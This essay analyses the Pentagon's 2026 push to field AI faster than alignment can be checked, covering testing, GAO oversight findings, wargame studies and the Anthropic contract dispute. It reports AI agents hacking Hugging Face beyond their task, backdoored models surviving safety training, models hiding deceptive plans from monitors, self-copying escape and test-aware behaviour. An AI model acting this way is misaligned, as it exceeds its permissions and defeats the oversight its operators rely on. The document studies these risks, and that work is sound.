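In the January 2026 Department of War memo that ordered an "AI-first" military, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to recognize that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The memo contains no estimate of either risk. Hegseth then told the Pentagon's AI office to measure how quickly its leading projects deploy AI. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for now judging success by the speed of adoption and ignoring reliability. This is a little unfair because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though he asked for no measures of alignment.

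### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth did not define alignment. A safety researcher would take him to mean that some AI systems may pursue goals other than those their commanders set. Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu read the sentence in roughly this way in *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper. This technical reading is plausible because the next paragraph of the memo is about getting frontier models to soldiers.

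CNAS quotes a broader definition from the online lexicon of the Pentagon's AI office, which defines alignment as "a measure of whether artificial intelligence models represent human preferences or values". The definition doesn't specify whose values count, so a model that refuses to help plan a lawful strike may match its developer's values well but a commander's badly.

Hegseth may also have had politics in mind. Later in the memo, under a heading that rejects "Utopian Idealism", he bans models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and demands models free of supplier rules that limit lawful military uses. An official who reads the two passages together could conclude that a badly aligned model is merely one that lacks some company's preferred values. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the objectivity rule confuses technical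 needs with politics. In the institute's *Tech leader*, he agrees that military AI has to get facts right but asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets.

"Imperfect alignment" could instead mean that offices should start work before all their plans match, which would suit a paragraph about speed. Hegseth uses forms of "align" twice more in the memo, both times about policies that should agree with one another.

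The wording doesn't settle which reading is right. The technical reading is the one worth testing, because Hegseth ranked the danger from hostile states above the danger from misaligned AI only if that reading is correct. Even then, he didn't specify how imperfect the alignment is allowed to be, or whether the limit is the same for software that fills in forms and software that plans attacks.

### The case for speed

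Hegseth's ranking is right only if the adversary is real and armed, delay leads to deaths, misalignment is uncertain, and the military can correct its mistakes later.

Ukraine is already at war with Russia, but in Washington the argument is mostly about China. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate in which the team favoring the speed-first strategy argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that moving first is the best deterrent. Their opponents agreed that faster development matters but doubted that rapid acceleration would make the United States safer. Facing a real enemy also doesn't justify rushing every kind of AI, since Ukraine most urgently needs small recognition models.

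Delay does obvious harm at the Ukrainian front. If a drone that guides itself is several times as likely to hit, as Bondar estimated, every month without it lets more Russian vehicles through. The harm is harder to see in Washington, but officials there believe delay hurts them too. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, thinks the Pentagon has long used too little AI. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on the government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release.

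Aaron Estes, a former defense official who now works for a security company, makes a more careful argument for speed in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. He thinks that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to the side that connects them to its data and command systems faster.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, disputes the idea that a country gains security by dropping its safety rules. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI shrank from nine percent to two in 13 months, so a lead gained by cutting rules may not last. He also argues that clear rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. The shrinking gap is a good argument against expecting lasting dominance but a weaker one against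 Estes, because if everyone soon has similar models, it matters more who puts them to use first.

Supporters of speed are right that misalignment is an uncertain risk. Experts disagree widely about it, and CNAS acknowledged in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that models had behaved worse in contrived experiments than in ordinary use. But an uncertain risk can still be a large one. American planners prepare for China's military AI without knowing how good it is. Anyone who treats uncertainty about misalignment as a reason not to wait should explain why the two risks call for different treatment. One explanation could be that a rival looks for weaknesses on purpose, whereas nobody is trying to build a misaligned model.

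The case for speed depends most on being able to correct mistakes later. Hegseth wants soldiers to try AI in the field, report problems within days and get updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Armed forces have learned from deadly software failures before. In 1991 a timing error kept a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to CNAS, such incidents led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace its rules and find the faulty one.

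Engineers can't do this with a neural network, whose behavior comes from up to trillions of learned numbers. If a misaligned targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, an upgrade may only make it better at finding them. Misalignment can also stay hidden. Anthropic researchers trained models to cause harm only after a specific trigger, and the models passed standard safety tests and kept the hidden behavior through further safety training. Because the researchers planted the fault, the experiment isn't evidence that such faults arise on their own, but it suggests that an update might not remove one. It is therefore reasonable to hope that malfunctions can be fixed later, but much riskier to count on this for misalignment.

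### The case for putting misalignment first

Some people put misalignment first because they think it could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the people building AI believe it could do so by the end of the decade. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance above 10 percent. This is one researcher's personal estimate, more than three times the 3 percent from the forecasting tournament on existential risks. Even at 3 percent, the expected loss of life would exceed that of almost any war.

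An AI system's escape may be irreversible, unlike a military defeat, from which a country can sometimes recover. CNAS identifies two abilities that could make misalignment irreversible. A model that is good at hacking could copy itself to outside computers, leaving its operators with few ways to change it or shut it down. A model that helps build its successors could pass its faults on to them, for example through the training data it writes. Armed forces may be among the first to face an escape, because they are the most likely to use models with advanced offensive hacking skills.

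Misalignment may also be more likely in military use, though researchers have hardly tested this. War produces situations that training did not cover, and the enemy tries to create more. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A military model may have to keep secrets, deceive an enemy and support the use of force, but only when authorized. Training a model to deceive in some situations without making it more deceptive in others is harder than training it to be honest.

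Work on misalignment needs lead time because faults are hard to find and remove after training, and some obvious remedies make them worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes spot a plan to deceive in it. Training a model to stop writing such plans may only teach it to hide them. CNAS warns that government buyers could encourage this by rejecting models whose reasoning looks suspicious. Competing companies also have little reason to move scarce staff and computing power to problems that may come later. If a government waits for proof of a serious problem, the tools to deal with it may not exist.

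Supporters of rapid adoption can fairly reply that early research may study the wrong systems, and that engineers learn most from AI that people use. This holds as long as failures stay small enough to learn from.

Some people who stress control over AI do not expect it to cause extinction. Paul Scharre told Rodriguez that keeping humans in control of warfare is essential to a safe transition to more powerful AI. He worries that nobody knows how to end a war that machines fight at superhuman speed. The podcast also covers Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American nuclear missiles in 1983. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, but an automated response might have left him no time to decide.

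CNAS thinks the Pentagon can pursue both speed and alignment. It shares Hegseth's sense of urgency but expects trust to replace ability as the main limit on military AI. For instance, a model that analyzes intelligence well is more useful with access to more secrets, but commanders will hesitate to give it that access if they doubt its goals. If so, alignment research would help the United States get ahead. But this prediction assumes that buyers will turn down models they distrust, and Hegseth has told officials to accept some of that risk.

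### A break-even calculation

Illustrative numbers make the disagreement more precise. Suppose that a delay for testing raises the chance of military defeat by 1 percentage point, that defeat would do 1 unit of harm, and that a catastrophic AI failure would do 100 units. The delay then adds 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 units of expected harm. If testing cuts the chance of such a failure by *r*, it prevents 100 × *r* units of expected harm. The delay is worthwhile if 100 × *r* is greater than 0.01, which means that *r* must be greater than 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points.

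More generally, the delay pays if

*r* > (increase in the chance of defeat) × (cost of defeat ÷ cost of the AI failure).

The worst failure does far more harm in some systems than in others. A drone's target tracker cannot cause a catastrophe of 100 units. At worst, it hits the wrong vehicles or misses the right ones until its users withdraw it. In the table, this harm is assumed to be 0.05 units, and everything else stays the same.

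| | Drone's target tracker | Frontier model that runs a network of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Delay raises the chance of defeat by | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
| Cost of defeat | 1 unit | 1 unit |
| Cost of the worst AI failure | 0.05 units | 100 units |
| Delay pays if it cuts the chance of that failure by more than | 20 percentage points | 0.01 percentage points |

Delaying the tracker for long makes sense only if it is very unreliable. An army can find this out fairly easily, because trackers make many attempts and their misses show up on video. Whether to delay also depends on how much weight a government gives to the people a bad tracker would kill. If the government doubled the harm it assigns to a failure, to 0.1 units, the threshold would fall to 10 percentage points.

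The Pentagon is also working on networks of agents. Agent Network, one of Hegseth's seven projects, is meant to support everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The threshold is only 0.01 percentage points, and nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened. Testing might not reduce the chance at all if the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. The low threshold therefore justifies a delay only if people use the time for tests or safeguards that work.

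Someone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can use this formula to justify any delay. People can also disagree about how much harm defeat would do. Ukraine's government might reasonably put it at 50 units, because defeat could end the country, and the threshold for the network of agents would then rise to 0.5 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that one country's delay makes a catastrophe less likely, which is doubtful if its rivals keep building the same systems. It also treats testing only as a military disadvantage, although an army can lose because its weapons don't work. Even so, the two thresholds are so far apart that Hegseth's statement, which he applied to both the tracker and the network of agents, could easily be right about the tracker and wrong about the network.

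### The harm that military AI does now

Other critics think both camps overlook the harm that military AI already does. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the debate about dangerous uses of AI models had focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected the surveillance and targeting that already put civilians at risk.

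*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) is harsher, accusing people in the AI industry of using talk of an arms race and of speculative "existential" risks to discard the strict safety thresholds that engineers developed in the nuclear age. The accusation fits Hegseth, who cited a race as grounds for accepting more risk, but not researchers who cite existential risk as a reason to slow down.

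Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also doubts that AI companies are the right ones to advise the military on risk. Pentagon contracts credited them with "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". She called this claim dubious in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had just broken into other companies' networks during tests.

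Sam Biddle's main example is the false report about a Chinese ship, which a US analyst wrote with a chatbot during the war with Iran. Biddle complains that politicians and the media keep asking whether rogue AI will end humanity, but few ask the Pentagon. He finds the usual doomsday stories vague about how a language model would kill everyone, whereas a fight over the ship could have led to war between nuclear powers. CNN's original story similarly presented people acting on false information from AI as a more immediate danger than AI going out of control, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

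The incident is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot error can have grave consequences. Biddle goes further and writes that it could have led to human extinction. That would have required American forces to board the ship, China to respond with force, and the fighting to become nuclear. This scenario is hardly more detailed than the stories he calls fuzzy. He also compares the AI companies' hacking incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after launch. The comparison leaves out that many of the Hugging Face agents had recognized in writing that the attack was outside their task.

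Kenneth Payne of King's College London put several language models through simulated nuclear crises. In *Code Red for Humanity?*, Marcus (2026) relays a report that multiple models chose the nuclear option in 95 percent of cases, and he concludes that generative AI is far too unreliable for life-or-death decisions. The result is a good reason not to let officers rely on such a model for advice about escalation without much more testing. The figure is still a poor guide to a real crisis, because the models may have treated the exercise as a game and no commander had to approve their choices.

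Better alignment would not prevent all of these harms. Salvaggio (2026), in *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment*, argues that a language model can make extreme violence seem reasonable to the generals planning a war and the public trying to understand it, even while doing just what its users ask. He also thinks it is naive to rely on companies to build ethical models, since a government can override a company that objects. A simpler remedy would have been enough in the ship's case. If analysts had been required to label AI-written intelligence and trace it to its sources, officers would have known what they were reading, whatever they thought about superhuman AI.

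### Whether one danger crowds out the other

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, claims that talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from existing harms, including "AI war machines". *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial, published before the recent incidents, that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI already poses risks.

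Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks, another about immediate harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was or how much it would matter. The table compares the group that read about existential risks with the control group.

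| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States | AI's capability to cause them up 0.18 points (5-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain | Impact down 0.42, likelihood up 0.36 (10-point scales) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States | Impact up 0.11, likelihood up 0.07 (10-point scales), neither distinguishable from zero |

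The drop of 0.42 points in May is the only result that supports the distraction theory. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The existential headlines did raise belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but readers still thought immediate harms were more likely. Hoes showed no obvious sympathy for the existential view, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that she called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results.

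The experiments measured public concern right after people read a few headlines. The immediate harms studied were mainly ones such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, so the results are only indirect evidence about concern over airstrikes. They also don't show how governments divide their limited time.

Warnings of extinction may also hold too little public attention to distract people from other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that such warnings had not mobilized people for long, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships or mental health. The incidents of 2026 may have changed this. By September, Biddle was describing a "global panic", with one proposal in Congress for an emergency "kill switch" and another to halt AI development.

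Biddle wrote only ten days after CNN's story, which was too soon to tell whether politicians were ignoring the Chinese ship while they worked on those proposals. If they were, that would be some evidence of crowding out in government. Secrecy could also explain a weak response, since members of Congress can't easily hold a public hearing on a classified intelligence report.

Congress has shown it can deal with both dangers in one law. CNAS notes that the defense authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. Hegseth's memo doesn't look like distraction either. If he meant alignment in the technical sense, he had noticed the danger from misaligned AI and decided that delay was worse.

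## What faster fielding does to testing

Testing takes some of the time that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to save. It is also when a military could discover that a model is malfunctioning or misaligned, before soldiers depend on it.

### From requirement to monitoring

An American weapon or software system normally begins with a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do and in what conditions. A drone's recognition software, for example, might have to find nine out of ten trucks at one kilometer, in sun and rain. Engineers then run developmental tests to find faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Software also needs an authorization to operate, the security approval that lets it run on a military network. Once the system is in use, its managers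 should keep checking that it performs as well as it did in the tests.

Officials often describe progress with technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operation). Browne and Bailey point out that this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They also propose that every system meet a minimum standard in five areas: alignment, evidence from testing, oversight, data, and the readiness of its users. A vision model trained mostly on desert images would fall short on data if the army planned to use it in a jungle, however well the prototype had worked.

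The Pentagon has already adapted some of its rules to AI. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), by Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, one Pentagon test manual requires government testers to use data independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model cannot pass because it was trained on the test data. Courtney also describes the assurance case, a structured argument that uses test results to show that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses.

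### Why a general-purpose model is hard to test

Recognition software has one task, so testers can count its errors. But an officer can ask the same large language model to summarize a report and to rank targets, and nobody can list in advance everything that three million Pentagon staff might ask it. That makes it hard to write an assurance case for the model.

The model's answer also depends on the prompt, which includes the question and any accompanying instructions and documents. Rewording the question or connecting the model to a new tool can change the answer. Testers therefore learn how a model behaves in a particular setup. If a unit later rewrites the instructions, the results may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

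An update changes the model but leaves the setup the same. Companies release new versions every few months or more often. A version that is better on average can still be worse at the one task a headquarters cares about, so strictly speaking, each version needs its own tests.

Independent test data is also hard to guarantee. Developers rarely disclose all their training text, so testers who take questions from published sources cannot be sure the model hasn't seen them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post about a recent government audit, an Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency, and a Marine Corps respondent reported that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems.

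Even a perfect test record supports only a limited claim about rare failures. If a model fails in a share *p* of its uses, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance drops to 5 percent after about 3,000 tests. Testers therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 to be as confident that it is below 1 in 100,000. A computer can put that many short questions to a model fairly quickly, but nobody can hold 3,000 staff exercises with real officers every time a supplier updates its model.

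The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. If a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them, more tests of the same kind won't help.

### What Hegseth's memo changes

In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth made it a "primary procurement criterion" that new models be put into use within 30 days of their public release, so a supplier that cannot meet that deadline may lose the contract.

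According to Courtney, an authorization to operate routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. Meeting the deadline would mean cutting even a three-month process by two-thirds. The Army has an extra difficulty because approval for its office network doesn't cover disconnected devices in the field, which need a separate assessment.

Some of that time does little for safety. Courtney gives the example of AI that predicts when aircraft engines will need repair. If the Navy wanted to adapt such a system from the Air Force for ships' turbines, its testers would start again and wouldn't even be required to read the Air Force's results. The services have no common standard for how much evidence is enough. Courtney proposes a shared certification pathway with several tiers, which could save months without removing any useful tests. The Navy would still need to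 test the system on its own turbines.

Hegseth chose a quicker remedy, a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, meaning rules the Pentagon made for itself. The board cannot waive laws such as the defense authorization act for 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop standards and testing procedures for AI models. But much of the detailed guidance on testing AI is the Pentagon's own, so the board could waive it. Courtney complains that the board deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise, without creating a faster process for the next model.

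Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where he wanted to eliminate "blockers". This could mean removing whatever holds up testing, but the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which makes testing itself one of the obstacles. An official could cite it to buy better test equipment or to skip a test. In the next sentence, Hegseth tells officials to approach risk as if they were at war, which favors reading testing as an obstacle.

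The memo's incentives also favor speed. Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how much it helps their mission. A chatbot that gives confident, convenient answers could score well on usage even if some of those answers are wrong. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

The Pentagon had weakened its independent testing before the memo. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work before they reach troops. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. The office was back up to 45 positions by September. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in a June 2026 report. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster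 risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes that report.

The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being canceled. As of February 2026, the list covered only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programs. The reorganization also closed the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, although the office set up new units for cyber and space. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but found no confirmed cases.

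Hegseth defended his wider changes in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that buying something that might fail is better than leaving soldiers without it. This works if someone discovers the failure before the fighting starts; otherwise, the risk moves from the program office to the soldiers.

### The October review of responsible AI

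GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated October 14, 2026, examines the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which the Pentagon calls "Responsible AI". According to the report, officials adopted ethical principles in 2020, turned them into six tenets in a 2021 memo, and drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. They thought soldiers would adopt AI faster if given good reason to trust it. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete.

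GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six respondents had identified some, four had not |
| Project requirements | Four respondents said they did not align with the responsible-AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
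| Staff of the division that promotes responsible AI | Three of ten authorized posts filled in February 2026 |

The six projects with identified risks may not be the worst, because careful teams are more likely to find risks. The four with none identified might be harmless, or nobody might have looked hard enough. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a test done before deployment goes out of date once the enemy adapts or the supplier replaces the model.

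Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were in a memo and not binding. Most teams had taken at least first steps to follow them, and some projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Requirements are still the easiest place to put a safeguard, since testers normally check a system against its requirements and may never test for anything they leave out.

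Ten selected projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) notes that the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025. Respondents answered about five months before Hegseth issued his memo, so his order can't have caused the gaps. When he told the department to move faster, parts of it were already unsure how they would monitor the AI they had.

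The Pentagon's council for coordinating work on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance for generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). That explanation is plausible because the office has so few people, and the guidance was also useful safety work. But staff in four parts of the Pentagon said that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration would have helped with.

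GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had carried out neither by October 22, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would. Officials had earlier told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganized.

### Language models in simulated crises

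Some of the most important situations to test are too dangerous to stage, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they do in a crisis.

The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each game, one model controlled eight countries for 14 turns and chose among 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. They ran ten games per model in each of three scenarios, which started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

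All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In the scenario without a crisis, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly useful as history.

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of them, which is the source of the widely reported 95 percent figure. About three-quarters of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, but all-out nuclear war was much less common. No model ever surrendered or fully gave way to its opponent.

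The 95 percent is a share of games, each involving many decisions, so it doesn't mean that a model asked for advice would recommend a nuclear strike 95 percent of the time. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often human players would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules. People sometimes take risks in war games that they would never take in office.

Even if the models did not treat the crisis as a game, a simulation may poorly predict the advice they would give in a real one. The models learned from many stories and strategy texts in which crises get worse. They also made the decisions themselves, whereas a real headquarters would more likely ask a model to compare options, then weigh its answer against other intelligence. A simulation could also understate the risk of escalation if a model suspects a test and behaves more cautiously than it would in a real war.

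Payne's most useful result for testers may be the effect of a deadline. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. Testers who had tried only the open-ended version would have concluded that the model was cautious. Real crises usually have deadlines, and they may have many other features that testers didn't think to include.

### Whether human approval catches the errors

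The usual safeguard against an unreliable adviser is to have a person make the final decision, which only works if that person notices when the advice is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The descriptions of how well tested the adviser was varied.

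People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the system. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew a lot. If soldiers are similar, a short introduction to AI could make them worse at catching errors than no training. But the participants were members of the public, who had no military training and no responsibility for the result. An experienced officer might check more carefully, or might check less after reviewing a thousand targets in a week.

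The experiment also suggests that training can help if it is extensive enough. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that soldiers have to understand an AI system's limits to recognize when they should not leave a decision to it. He thought the shortage of responsible-AI staff could make this harder to teach.

An approver who understands AI still needs the original evidence to compare the advice with, as the false report about a Chinese ship and the outdated record of the school in Minab showed. The approver also needs enough time to look at that evidence, and faster targeting tends to reduce that time.

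### What early use can reveal

Fielding a system sooner can also make it safer. Testers cannot anticipate everything soldiers will do with it or an enemy will do to it, and problems they missed may appear in the first week of use. Hegseth's plan for feedback within days is meant to catch such problems, and Ukrainian developers near the front already work this way.

GAO partly agrees with him. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of companies that bring complex products to market quickly, and concluded that better testing could speed up weapons programs. The companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly in small steps and ask users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would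 have required test plans to include continuous user input, because it thought its existing policy covered this.

The companies have users try early versions during development, while the company can still delay the launch. Under Hegseth's method, a model that reaches every headquarters within 30 days is already in use when the reports come in.

Early use is best at revealing errors that are frequent and visible. Suppose staff send a model a million requests a day, and it makes a particular mistake once in 100,000 requests. Running 3,000 tests before deployment would have only about a 3 percent chance of finding the mistake. In use, it would occur about ten times a day, and someone would probably report it within a week. If the requests are for routine paperwork, the mistakes do little damage in the meantime.

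A misaligned model may produce no such reports. If it behaves badly only in a nuclear crisis, or only when it has access to weapons and there is no sign of monitoring, a year of ordinary office work contains no examples, even at a million requests a day. Users also report only what they notice, so persuasive wrong answers go unreported. If the supplier then trains the next version on users' ratings, the training may reward answers that officers find convincing, which is the problem Bengio and colleagues described with human evaluators.

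A headquarters can replace a faulty model overnight, but it cannot take back a missile, and an opponent who sees the launch will not wait for the model to be fixed before responding. Early use therefore makes most sense for work that people can check and undo. Before a model has any influence on targeting or crisis decisions, armed forces need to test it in rehearsals with realistic deadlines and false information. Even then, a model that recognizes the rehearsal could behave differently in a war.

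## The dispute over who may limit military use

A military can test a model before relying on it, and a supplier can refuse to sell it for tasks the model does badly. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

### The demand and the two refusals

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, the year Palantir agreed to bring it onto classified networks. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed and sets out facts that neither side disputed. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security customers. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic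 for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

Claude Gov came with a usage policy, a list of what customers must not do with the product. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, which its commercial policy did not. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and what Anthropic called "lethal autonomous warfare".

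In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In his January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

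Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, emailed each other draft contract language for three months. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But if Anthropic still refused by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally applied to firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

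Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

Late that night, hours before the war with Iran began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon. He said the Pentagon had accepted red lines similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). Three days later, the two sides added explicit language against domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data bought from companies. The update, in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026),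 also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, from the agreement unless they sign a new one.

The Pentagon was willing to accept similar limits from OpenAI, probably in part because of how they were worded. *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI's contract refers to existing laws on surveillance and military AI. Anthropic wanted its two prohibitions to apply even where the law permitted the use. Anthropic's public argument with the Pentagon, which became the central question in court, may be another reason.

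### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| First decision | March 26: suspends the designation and both orders against Anthropic | April 8: leaves the designation in force |
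| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Request for a rehearing by the full court |

In April the appeals judges were deciding only whether to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the order quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order came out on the same day as the ceasefire with Iran, but the ceasefire did not last, so the judges' caution was reasonable.

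In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin found the email hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

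The government had by then dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic has no access to the model once the Pentagon has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

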